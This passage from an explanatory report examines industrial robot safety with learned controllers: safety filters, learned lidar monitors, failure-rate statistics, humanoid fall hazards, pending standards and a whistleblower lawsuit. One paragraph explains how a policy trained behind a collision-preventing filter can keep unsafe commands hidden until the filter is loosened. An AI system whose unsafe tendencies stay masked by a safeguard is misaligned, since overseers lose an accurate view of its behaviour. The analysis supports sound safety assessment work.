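where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number chosen by the designer. Suppose h is the gap between robot and person, minus the smallest gap allowed, and α is 2 per second. With half a metre to spare, the gap may shrink by up to 1 metre per second. If the learned controller commands 0.6 metres per second, the filter changes nothing, and if it commands 1.5, the filter reduces this to 1.0. With only 0.1 metres to spare, the limit is 0.2 metres per second. The robot slows down smoothly and never crosses the boundary, provided that the person stands still and the measurements are right.

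If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second with half a metre to spare, the same rule requires the robot to retreat at 0.6 metres per second. No command satisfies the rule if a wall or another worker is behind the robot, which is one reason a filter can't replace the independent stop. Another is that the filter often runs on the same computer and uses the same position data as the learned controller.

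Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a test of the safety envelope, a broader design that the German research institute developed for Hitachi. The envelope surrounds a learned controller with software that checks, monitors and protects it. In simulation, a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning moved a cube to a target while a worker entered its space in various ways. Over 10,000 scenarios, each protective measure made more of them end safely, and all the measures together worked better than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the arm would have finished safely anyway. This reduced output, but the institute considered the loss acceptable.

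The institute's account gives no safety rates, so we can't tell how many collisions remained. Even if all 10,000 runs had ended safely, the true rate of unsafe runs could still have been as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the usual 95% bound. The robot on the aisle route triggered 48,000 stops in a year. If each stop were an encounter like the simulated ones, about 14 of them would be unsafe at that rate. Simulations of this size can show that a filter helps, but the low failure rates that a safety function needs have to come from simpler hardware and better-understood failure statistics.

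Work on real machines has also started outside factories. Heydari Shahna (2025), in *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, combined a neural network with a conventional controller under two safety layers with different degrees of authority. In trials, a 4-metre-long wheeled machine followed circular and S-shaped courses. Following a planned course is easier than avoiding a worker who may turn round at any moment.

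A filter can also hide a problem in the learned controller. If a policy trains behind a filter that prevents collisions, and loses no reward when the filter intervenes, training does little to discourage the commands that would have caused them. The machine may look safe for months, until someone loosens the filter to gain speed. Recording every correction would reveal the problem earlier, because the log would show the policy's original commands.

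### What a stop does not cover

Speed and separation monitoring assumes that a robot is hazardous only while it is moving. Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* attributes this assumption to Clara Vu of Veo Robotics, a company that sold such systems. The assumption is reasonable for collisions with the arm, but not for everything the arm carries or is connected to. Some legged robots also fall over when a stop cuts their power.

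A load can fall after the arm has stopped. If cutting the power also switches off a vacuum gripper, a 10 kg casting held 1.5 metres up falls and hits the floor with about 147 joules of energy. The 10 kg robot in the force example has about 0.3 joules when moving at 0.25 metres per second, nearly 500 times less. Designers can use a gripper whose springs hold it closed without power, but the same springs can keep a worker's finger trapped.

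After a stop, energy remains stored in hydraulic and pneumatic lines, in compressed springs and in any part that gravity can pull down. The 2025 standard for robot cells, ISO's *Robotics*, therefore covers hazardous energy, loss of power and holding positions. Brakes that hold a raised arm protect the person underneath, but if the arm has already pinned someone, they also keep that person trapped. A cell therefore needs a way to move the arm after a stop, and people who know how to use it.

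Tools stay dangerous for different lengths of time after the arm stops. A grinding disc can keep spinning, and a soldering iron stays hot for minutes. A light curtain that stops the arm when someone reaches in would not prevent a cut or a burn, but both would be prevented by a guard that stays locked until the disc has stopped or the iron has cooled.

Machines can also be dangerous when they restart, as in the 2015 forklift death. Hartmann and colleagues list a restart interlock among the safety functions newly defined in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. The interlock keeps a machine still until someone deliberately restarts it, even if the obstacle that stopped it is gone. The same precaution would suit forklifts, although the standard is not written for them.

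In some chemical processes, shutting everything down creates a hazard. Suppose a reaction heats its vessel by 3 °C a minute without cooling and becomes uncontrollable at 45 °C above its working temperature. If an emergency system cut power to everything, including the cooling pump, operators would have 15 minutes to restore cooling. The safe response is to shut off the supply of raw material and keep the pump running. TR 5469's definition of a safety function allows for this, because the function's purpose is to achieve or maintain a safe state, which need not be a standstill.

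A robot that halts while pouring molten metal leaves the ladle tilted, and the metal keeps flowing. In a plant where stopping can be dangerous, a learned controller needs a conventional fallback that can keep the process running. It also needs independent protection against the specific hazard, such as a relief valve for excess pressure. Robot standards offer little help with these hazards. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition excludes explosive atmospheres, and the scope published by ISO (2025) appears to leave out loads such as molten metal and acids.

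## Can the safety function itself be a learned system?

A learned system can serve as the safety function only to a limited extent so far. One company says its AI camera, which stops a machine when a person comes too close, is certified for safety, but only at the scheme's lowest grade. No detector clearly based on learning seems to be certified at the higher grade that robot cells usually need. The main obstacle is proving that such a system fails rarely enough. Engineers can calculate how often a simple guard will fail, but a neural network's mistakes depend on what is in front of the sensor. Showing by ordinary testing that they are rare enough would take about three million hours.

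### What manufacturers hope to gain

A laser scanner detects that something has entered its field but can't identify it, so a robot stops for a trolley as well as for a person. Many scanners also scan only one horizontal plane. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* notes that robots with such sensors can miss overhead obstacles, low objects and people who aren't standing upright. The driverless forklift that killed a worker in 2015 could not detect him while he was under its forks.

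A learned detector could in principle cover the whole space, ignore the trolley and slow the robot only for people. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system with this aim. It distinguishes people from other objects and is meant to outperform light barriers.

A learned system could also shrink the protected zone, which is conventionally calculated by assuming that a person may move at full speed in any direction. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a worker's movements from camera images. The predicted regions had less than a seventh of the volume of the conventional worst-case regions, so a robot could work much closer to a person without stopping.

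### A learned monitor on a live production line

Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, has tried a learned safety monitor on its own electric-motor line in Pohang. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, written entirely by company employees, describes a station where workers used to solder three power cables into each motor by hand. The cables bend, the motors arrive in random positions, and each cable tip has only 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance in its hole.

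A two-armed robot took over the job, with a gripper on one arm and a soldering iron on the other. A conventional program sets the order of the steps and replays taught movements for the parts that don't vary. Learned controllers pick up the motor, insert the cables and guide the iron. Each of these tasks needed less than 20 minutes of real training data.

The unfenced cell produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. Each motor took 159 seconds on average, not counting safety slowdowns, compared with 141 seconds for an experienced worker. The running time excludes three stoppages, one for a jam in the solder feeder and two because the operator had forgotten to load cables.

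Of 324 cable operations, 322 succeeded. In both failures, the cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent and then snapped in with a jolt. The controller wrongly classified it as fully inserted while it was still vibrating, and ended the step. Neuromeka's engineers have since made the controller wait until the success signal has lasted half a second.

The safety monitor is a separate neural network. A 3D lidar, which measures distances with laser light, scans the station from one corner. Software divides the space into cubes 5 cm wide, and the network predicts ten times a second which cubes contain an obstacle. The robot's response depends on where the obstacle is.

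| Zone | Area | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The active workspace | More than 0.1% of the zone predicted occupied | Protective stop |
| Slow-down | A band reaching 0.3–0.6 m beyond the table | More than 0.1% of the zone predicted occupied | 70% of normal speed |

The published settings give a stop zone of 0.9 by 1.65 by 0.75 metres, divided into 8,910 cubes. If the percentage refers to cubes, the robot stops once the network marks nine of them. A flat hand lined up with the grid would fit into about eight, so the robot might not stop until the wrist enters too. The network may mark more cubes than a hand fills, but an assessor would want that measured.

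An assessor would also ask about the training data. In simulation, moving boxes of random sizes stood in for people. The network trained on them predicted obstacles where there were none, partly because the simulator lacked things such as cables and robot tubing. The engineers therefore added 7 minutes and 23 seconds of lidar data from the real cell with nobody near it, all labelled as free of obstacles. This taught the network what to ignore but gave it no examples of a real person to detect.

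The monitor slowed production less than a conventional rule did. Neuromeka's engineers recorded the production of 10 motors with workers present and replayed the data under different safety rules. Their monitor lengthened production by an estimated 9% compared with a robot that never slowed down. The conventional rule, which stopped the robot whenever the lidar registered anything within 0.2 metres of the table, lengthened it by 23%. But the comparison measured only delay, so a monitor that never detected anyone would have scored best, at 0%. The paper gives no rate of missed detections, and it describes the monitor as a "factory-validated research prototype" that is not certified.

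### Are the arms gentle enough if the monitor fails?

Neuromeka's supplementary notes describe a second safeguard, a check of how much kinetic energy the arms carry at the reduced speed. The faster arm reached 0.295 joules and the other 0.167. The notes compare these values with limits from SARA, an academic method for verifying robot movements. The last column below is calculated from the published figure, given that kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

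| Body part | Limit | Faster arm at 70% speed (0.295 J) | Faster arm at full speed (about 0.60 J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | Above | Above |
| Hand | 0.49 J | Below | Above |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | Below | Below |
| Upper arm | 1.50 J | Below | Below |
| Chest | 1.60 J | Below | Below |

The engineers left the face out of their assessment because the robot works between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor. A person's face is above that range when they stand upright, but can be within it when they bend over the table to look at a solder joint. According to the notes, cutting the reduced speed from 70% to about 43% of normal would meet the limit for the face.

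If the monitoring network misses a hand completely, the arm doesn't slow down and can hit the hand with more energy than the limit allows. The robot also has its own collision stop, but the reference Neuromeka gives for it describes a deep-learning method, so this back-up may be learned too. The energy limits don't cover trapped hands or burns from the soldering iron.

### What the performance levels require

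Each performance level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it fails to act and there is no warning. The limits below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure in | Failure-free test hours needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
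| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 333,000 hours | 1 million |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million hours | 3 million |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million hours | 30 million |

Level d, the usual target for robot cells, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation. To earn the level, a system must also satisfy assessors on its hardware structure, its self-tests, its protection against faults that disable two channels at once, and the way it was developed.

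The formulas for this rate in ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) assume that parts fail at a constant rate. In its draft, ISO told users to verify that this assumption fits their system. It fits a relay reasonably well, because nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail.

A fixed failure rate does not fit a learned detector. Suppose a network misses people who crouch in grey overalls on a grey floor. It may work perfectly otherwise, but it will miss them nearly every time, on every machine with the same software. The failure rate then depends on how often someone crouches there, which differs between factories and may change when a machine starts to jam more often. The failure is also harder to detect than a broken wire, which a self-test can find, because the network gives the same output when it misses a person as when the zone is clear.

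A learned system is hard to use as a safety function because nobody can list the inputs for which its output is wrong. David Brandt, the chief technology officer of Teradyne Robotics, told Automation World that AI for safety is developing conservatively partly because safety is deterministic and AI is probabilistic. That contrast is a little misleading, because performance levels are themselves failure rates, and a frozen network can give the same output every time it receives the same input.

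### How much can a test run prove?

Suppose that dangerous failures do occur at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%, which gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3.0 / T

Neuromeka's run lasted 5.17 hours. If the monitor had no dangerous failure in that time, the upper bound on its dangerous failure rate is about 0.58 per hour, or one every 1.7 hours. Establishing even this weak bound requires checking that the monitor caught every approach, and the paper reports no such check. The run shows that the cell can make motors, but provides almost no evidence of how reliably the monitor detects people.

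Reaching level d this way takes 3.0 million failure-free hours. One cell would need 342 years, and 1,000 identical cells would need 125 days. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining the network restarts the count, so a monitor that kept learning in use would never complete the test.

A large manufacturer could run a 125-day test across 1,000 cells, but it couldn't use its workers as test subjects. It could instead let a certified scanner protect them while the learned monitor ran alongside without controlling anything, then study every case in which their outputs differed. The result would hold only for the mix of people, clothing and tasks in those cells. The scanner is also a poor reference for people it can't detect, such as someone kneeling below its beam.

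Nobody tests conventional sensors for this long either, as supporters of learned monitors can fairly point out. Sonair, a maker of ultrasonic sensors, quotes a failure rate below 0.15 per million hours for one of its products, according to Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*. Proving that by observation would take about 20 million hours, so the figure almost certainly comes from a calculation. Engineers can calculate such a rate only because they understand how the parts fail. Makers of learned detectors need a substitute for that understanding, and there are several proposals.

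### Testing approaches instead of hours

A monitor can miss a person only when one is present, so a test can skip the time between approaches. In Pohang, the operator came to the cell every 12 to 15 minutes, or about 21 to 26 times during the run. At four approaches an hour, three million hours would include 12 million approaches. A test rig that staged one every ten seconds would complete them in 3.8 years, and 20 rigs would need about ten weeks.

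IEC 62998, a standard for sensors that protect people, already treats detection as something to be tested in its own right. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard emphasizes how dependably a sensor detects and how its surroundings affect it.

Thumm and colleagues took the idea furthest by counting wrong predictions and converting the count into failures per hour. Their system works as follows:

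1. Two cameras locate a worker's joints, and a learned model predicts where each joint will be until the robot could come to a stop. It also estimates its own uncertainty.
2. On recordings kept out of training, the researchers divide each actual error by the estimated uncertainty. They then choose a multiplier large enough to cover almost all of these ratios.
3. In use, the software draws a sphere around each predicted joint, with a radius equal to the uncertainty times the multiplier.
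4. The robot makes a movement only if it could still stop before touching any sphere.

Conformal prediction works with any model, however opaque, but it still needs data. With n calibration examples, the smallest failure probability it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a failure probability of one in a million takes about a million examples. The examples must also resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.

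Thumm and colleagues bound the rate of dangerous failures at 0.95 per million hours, with 99.999% confidence. That rate is just within the range for level d, though they call it "necessary but not sufficient" for the level. The figure assumes that the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the person worked there all the time, the same error rate per minute in the workspace would give about 25 dangerous failures per million hours, which is level a.

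The method also assumes that one person is present throughout, and the study leaves entry and exit from the workspace to future work. In many factory cells, the monitor has to act at the moment someone enters. The study is still the best evidence that a learned system can approach the required numbers, though under favorable conditions.

### When the test conditions no longer hold

Millions of staged approaches prove little about a situation that none of them included. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying statistically that a model's failure probability stays below a set value within a defined range of inputs. The certificate explicitly excludes inputs outside that range, and separate software has to detect them while the system is running.

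Conditions vary even within the range. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes a statistical test for learned lidar detectors in road vehicles. Engineers can use it to check whether a detector that met a performance target under one condition also meets it under another. A factory could use the same approach to check whether results from the day shift apply at night, when the lighting is different.

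Stopping is the cautious response when the robot detects an unfamiliar input, but frequent stops would cancel the gain in output. Thumm and colleagues' software instead falls back on its previous prediction of the person's movement, which reduced interruptions by 24% in their trial with a real robot. This is reasonable for a moment, because the earlier prediction remains useful briefly. However, if the detector of unfamiliar inputs accepts an image that it should have rejected, the spheres may be in the wrong place, so the safety calculation has to include the detector's miss rate.

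### Can several detectors cover for one another?

Combining detections from several images can reduce misses. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an aircraft braking system that accepts a sign as detected only after a learned detector has recognised it in a set number of images. A factory machine could instead stop when the detector finds a person in any one of three images. If the detector missed 1% of people in each image, and the misses were independent, it would miss a person in all three images one time in a million.

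But consecutive images show the same person in the same clothes and light, so whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next two. The person also keeps walking while the system waits for more images.

Different kinds of sensor share fewer weaknesses than sensors of the same kind. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes lidar and camera detectors for orchard robots, connected to a level e safety controller that compares their outputs and controls the emergency stop. It advises against one lidar method because its algorithm is too similar to one used with the cameras. If one channel finds a person but another finds no high-visibility vest, the disagreement could trigger a stop.

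The benefit depends heavily on how many misses the channels have in common. Suppose each of two detectors misses one approach in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both fail together once in a million approaches. If 5% of the misses have a shared cause, such as steam or a sheet of plastic in the way, both fail about once in 20,000 approaches, which is 50 times as often. Measuring such a small shared fraction takes a lot of testing.

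Structured assurance of the training data aims at the causes of missed detections. The developers list the postures, clothing, lighting and obstructions that the detector must handle, and show that the data and tests cover each one. Fraunhofer IKS outlines such a process for detecting people in industry, based on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. The institute also says that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical settings. Such a process would quickly have shown that Neuromeka's training data contained no real people. But it can't provide a failure rate, and the list may omit a situation in which the detector fails.

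Diverse sensing is probably the most convincing of these proposals, provided that one channel is a conventional sensor. The learned channel can then slow the robot early, and the conventional one stops it at close range. If the learned channel misses someone, the conventional sensor still protects them as usual, though the factory loses some production to the extra stop. The conventional sensor's zone can't shrink, however, so the factory gets fewer stops but saves no floor space.

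### Certified sensors that do not need learning

Some advantages of learned detection are available without machine learning. Sonair's ADAR One uses ultrasound to detect people and objects in three dimensions. According to Automation World, its software relies on signal processing and beamforming, which combines the echoes at several microphones to work out their direction. The testing company exida certified the sensor, which is rated at performance level d and safety integrity level (SIL) 2, the equivalent grade in a related scheme.

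Sick, a German sensor maker, sells a 3D camera that measures how long light takes to return from each point. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* gives its rating as level c. Both products can detect a person who is bending down, which a flat scanner might miss. But a sensor that only measures distance or echoes will also stop a robot for a cardboard box, so the main reason to use learning is still to tell people from objects.

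Among learned products, Invanta's camera sensor, which stops a machine when it detects a person in a critical zone, has the clearest claim to a certificate. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a SIL 1 rating, which is one level below Sonair's and allows between one and ten dangerous failures per million hours. Invanta calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind. A buyer should ask whether the assessors considered the network's failures to recognise people or mainly faults in the electronics, because the recognition failures are the new problem.

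Two other announcements mention both AI and safety certification, but neither shows that a learned safety function has been certified. Mantis Robotics (2026) advertises an arm with "Physical AI" that works without a fence at up to 10 metres per second, and says that all its safety features have a level d certificate. The company describes the detection as "range-based" but does not say that it is learned. Algorized (2026) announced an AI "Predictive Safety Engine" for a KUKA robot arm, which is supposed to recognise people and predict their intentions. The SIL 2 rating in that announcement belongs to the Texas Instruments radar sensor, not to the model that interprets its signals, and the model could misinterpret accurate data from the sensor.

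Larger companies are interested but cautious. Sick and the chip maker Nvidia are still exploring the use of AI for what they call "Dynamic Safety", according to B&I's *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety*.

### Where the new standard stands

Assessors currently have little agreed guidance on learned safety functions. TR 5469, the 2024 report that describes the three ways of combining AI with a safety function, sets no mandatory requirements, as Nemko Digital points out. Its successor is a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/IEC intend Part 1 to contain requirements and to be used with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will offer guidance, and Part 3 will give worked examples. The joint working group includes experts in AI and functional safety, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

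None of the three parts appears to be in force yet. ISO/IEC registered the project in its present form on 6 May 2024. Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026. Voting and comments on it were scheduled to close on 11 April, and the text of Part 3 can still change before publication.

The specification could make assessments more consistent, for example by defining what evidence a developer has to provide about training data. Consistency will matter more once the EU's Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety functions with self-evolving behaviour. Until the requirements are final, a manufacturer that wants a learned detector at level d has to agree with its assessor, case by case, on what evidence is enough.

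## Why are humanoid robots harder to make safe?

A humanoid robot that walks on two legs is harder to make safe mainly because it falls over when it loses power. Cutting the power stops a fixed arm, but a walking robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power can make a machine as heavy as an adult fall on someone nearby. For now, factories keep legged humanoids behind barriers or choose humanoids with wheels. Robot makers have announced several designs meant to let legged robots work beside people, but they have published very little about how well these designs work.

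### How much energy does a fall release?

An object of mass m that drops by a height h releases energy E = mgh, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. If an 80 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres, it releases about 706 joules. That is more than 2,000 times the energy of the slow 10 kg arm in the earlier force example, which carries about 0.3 joules. Some humanoids are heavier. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) gives the mass of Digit 5, the newest model from the US company Agility Robotics, as 128.8 kg. The same drop would release about 1,140 joules.

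A person nearby would absorb only part of this energy. Some goes into the floor and some into bending the robot's joints, and the robot hits a standing person before it has finished falling. A simple model treats the robot as a stiff, uniform pole 1.8 metres tall that tips over around its feet. Its top reaches a person standing 1 metre away at a tilt of about 34 degrees. By then the centre of mass has dropped only 15 centimetres, releasing about 119 joules. The top is moving at 3 metres per second and hits like a mass of about 27 kg. If it strikes a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg, about 71 joules go into compressing the body, or a tenth of the full 706.

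Even a tenth is far too much, because the formula for power and force limiting gives a peak force of about 1,900 newtons, nearly seven times the impact limit for the chest. The formula is unreliable at such high forces, but it would have to overestimate the force about sevenfold to change the conclusion. The robot also keeps falling after the first contact and may pin the person underneath. It hits a crouching person later in the fall, when the top of the pole is moving at up to 7 metres per second.

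The risk of a fall also enlarges the area that people have to stay out of. In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, a distance of 1.19 metres gave a robot arm enough room to stop. A robot 1.8 metres tall could stop at that distance from a person and still fall onto them.

### Stopping without falling

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller. Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot, which can intervene if the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision.

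Agility Robotics also added a category 1 stop to its humanoid robot, Digit. The motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d. That rating covers the controller's functions and does not measure how likely the robot is to stay upright.

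The stop circuit of a fixed arm can cut the power even if the control software has crashed. In a category 1 stop, a balancing robot still needs its battery, leg motors, balance sensors and balance software after the stop command, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. If the balance software is a learned controller, a learned system becomes part of a safety function, even if the designers did not intend this.

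Agility judged that these measures were still not enough to guarantee people's safety. Every humanoid it has deployed therefore works behind physical barriers.

### Where humanoids work now

Agility's robots work at nine customer sites and have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Customers include the car-parts maker Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company. At one car-parts factory, the robots work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes barriers about waist high. A barrier of that height keeps people out, but a 1.8-metre robot standing beside it could topple over it, so the robot has to keep its distance from the barrier.

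The 65,000 hours are weak evidence of how safe the robots would be next to people, because barriers kept people away. Even if nobody was seriously injured in that time, the true rate could be as high as one serious injury in about 22,000 hours (the usual 95% upper bound), or about 11 years of full-time work. A count of falls would be more informative, but makers do not seem to publish one.

Barriers also take up space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each needs walls measuring "10-by-20", presumably in feet. Those enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres, so makers and customers have a strong commercial reason to get rid of them.

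The humanoid that Siemens tested at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, has wheels instead of legs. Siemens (2026) announced in April that the HMND 01 Alpha, built by the British company Humanoid, moved 60 containers an hour, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in over 90% of its autonomous pick-and-place attempts. According to Siemens' *Humanoids loading crates and robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* (2026), the trial lasted two weeks, and the robot set the containers down at a handoff point where workers took over. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) describes the setting as live logistics operations, but it repeats the company's figures and does not independently confirm them.

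Siemens does not say in its announcements what separated the robot from the workers. Separation matters because a success rate just above 90% would mean about six failures an hour at that pace, and someone may have to walk up to the robot to deal with each one. Tasks of this kind recur in Layne's count of robot deaths.

More people will soon work near humanoid robots. Agility reports about $300 million in orders spread over several years. According to Siemens, the Chinese sewing-machine maker Jack Technology has ordered 2,000 humanoid robots to make clothes.

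### Designs for working without a barrier

Makers are trying several ways to protect people from a humanoid that may fall. Only the first two designs in this table have a public record of use in a factory.

| Design | Purpose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard safety controller with a category 1 stop | Brings the robot to rest before the power goes off | In use on Digit, behind barriers |
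| Wheeled base | Keeps the robot upright without power | Two-week trial at Siemens |
| Kneeling or sitting | Lowers the robot when a person comes close | Promotional video of Digit 5 |
| Controlled collapse | Makes a failing robot fold up on the spot | Account by the founder of Neura Robotics |
| Sensors around the workspace | Give the robot more information about where people are | Account by the supplier, Fort Robotics |
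| Nvidia's safety computer | Detects hazards and stops the robot | Announcement; part of Digit 5 |

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that it moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance, and may squat into a seated position if the person comes very close. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Sitting helps because a robot that is stable in that position can lose power without toppling.

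The movement only works if it finishes before the person is within reach of a fall. Suppose the robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect someone and 1 second to sit down. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.9 metres in that time, and a fall can reach another 1.8 metres, so the robot has to detect the person at least 3.7 metres away. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Blind corners are where a robot is least likely to detect someone from 3.7 metres away.

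Digit 5 also relies on AI to detect people, which again raises the problem of proving that a learned detector misses them rarely enough. Before the launch, Agility's chief executive told McKinsey that making a humanoid safe around people was a hard problem but "we have solved it". The company's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, was more cautious in September, describing the robot's computing hardware as part of a safety case that Agility was still building. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. TecnoAndroid reports that selected customers will get access in the first half of 2027, with general release by the end of that year.

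David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told the Wall Street Journal that if a joint such as a knee stops responding, the company's 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building". The fall still releases about 700 joules, but most of this energy should go into the robot and the floor beneath it. Unlike kneeling, a controlled collapse doesn't require the robot to detect a person, but the remaining joints must fold as planned. Reger's description doesn't cover a sudden loss of all power.

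A wheeled base avoids most of the risk of falling. Dexmate, a Californian start-up, puts its robots' batteries and electronics in the base to keep the centre of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin said "It will not fall," which is true as long as the combined centre of mass of the robot and its load stays above the base. For example, a 60 kg robot whose wheels extend 0.3 metres from its centre would tip if it held more than 30 kg at 0.9 metres from its centre, and sudden braking could tip it with less. Limiting load and reach can prevent this, and an engineer can check the limit without knowing what the learned controller will do. But wheels are unsuited to stairs and uneven ground, and some wheeled robots balance actively, so they can fall like legged ones.

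Sensors mounted around the workspace can detect a person the robot's own cameras can't see, such as someone behind a rack. Fort Robotics makes controllers and software that combine such data from several sources. Agility's early experience shows the weakness of relying on an outside device, since the robot still needs a safe response when the connection drops. For a legged robot, that response has to come from equipment on board.

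Nvidia's system runs the safety software close to the software that does the work. Amit Goel, a senior director at the company, said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. More context could prevent needless stops, and a balancing robot risks falling each time it stops. However, sharing data makes the safety software less independent, so an assessor would need to know which data the safety software checks for itself.

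### The standard that does not exist yet

No published ISO standard covers the dangers specific to balancing robots in industry. According to a proposal published by BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, and the service-robot standard ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

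ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. It covers their use in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, so it would not apply to a humanoid steered by remote control.

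The text is a committee draft, so experts can still change its requirements. After the committee's review, ISO's member countries have to vote on it. The expert panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, according to Mint, at least six months after Digit 5 is due to go on general sale. Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO will develop a second part separately to cover the robot's integration into a particular application. The German standards institute DIN lists a European version of Part 1 as a project that began in January 2026.

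In the meantime, makers combine parts of existing standards with barriers and their own tests. Agility, for example, uses performance levels for its safety functions. It also contributes to ISO 25785-1, to a US technical report on the same subject, and to ISO/IEC TS 22440, the unfinished specification for AI in safety functions. Makers' experts know most about how these robots fail, but they also have an interest in requirements their products can meet. Until ISO 25785-1 is published, buyers have no agreed test for how often a humanoid may fall or how far from people it must be when it does.

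### Mishaps and a lawsuit

The humanoid mishaps that drew the most attention in 2026 happened in front of the public. Mint mentions one robot that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Neither incident involved a robot losing power and falling. Agility blames such accidents on companies that have not prioritized safety, though it competes with some of them.

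Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. No report of such an injury in a factory seems to have appeared since. This is only mildly reassuring because few humanoids are at work so far, many of them are behind barriers, and makers may not hear of every injury at a customer's site. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar robots on wheels and a bigger risk near people.

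The most serious public allegations come from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the US humanoid maker Figure AI. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

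In *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Thubron summarises the main allegations. Gruendel says he warned Figure's chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep into a steel refrigerator door, and that the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the complaint, says the skull claim concerns the Figure 02 model.

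Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. No ruling seems to have been reported, so the claims remain unproven. A court could decide why Figure dismissed him without deciding how dangerous its robots are. The gash and the skull claim concern the force of a moving robot, which a humanoid can exert without falling.

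## How is a deployment assessed before it starts and after it changes?

Before a robot starts work, assessors define its intended use, list how it could hurt someone during each task, and check that the protective measures work where it will be installed. International standards describe these steps, but they assume that an engineer can predict what the machine will do. Nobody can fully predict what a learned controller will do, so its assessment has to rely on limits that other equipment enforces. The assessment applies only to the software version, gripper, parts and floor plan that the assessors examined. If any of these changes, part of the assessment may be out of date.

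### The steps in the standards

ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machines, dates from 2010 and works as a loop:

1. The assessor sets the machine's limits, meaning its uses, users, space and lifetime.
2. The assessor identifies the hazards in each phase of its life, including cleaning and repair.
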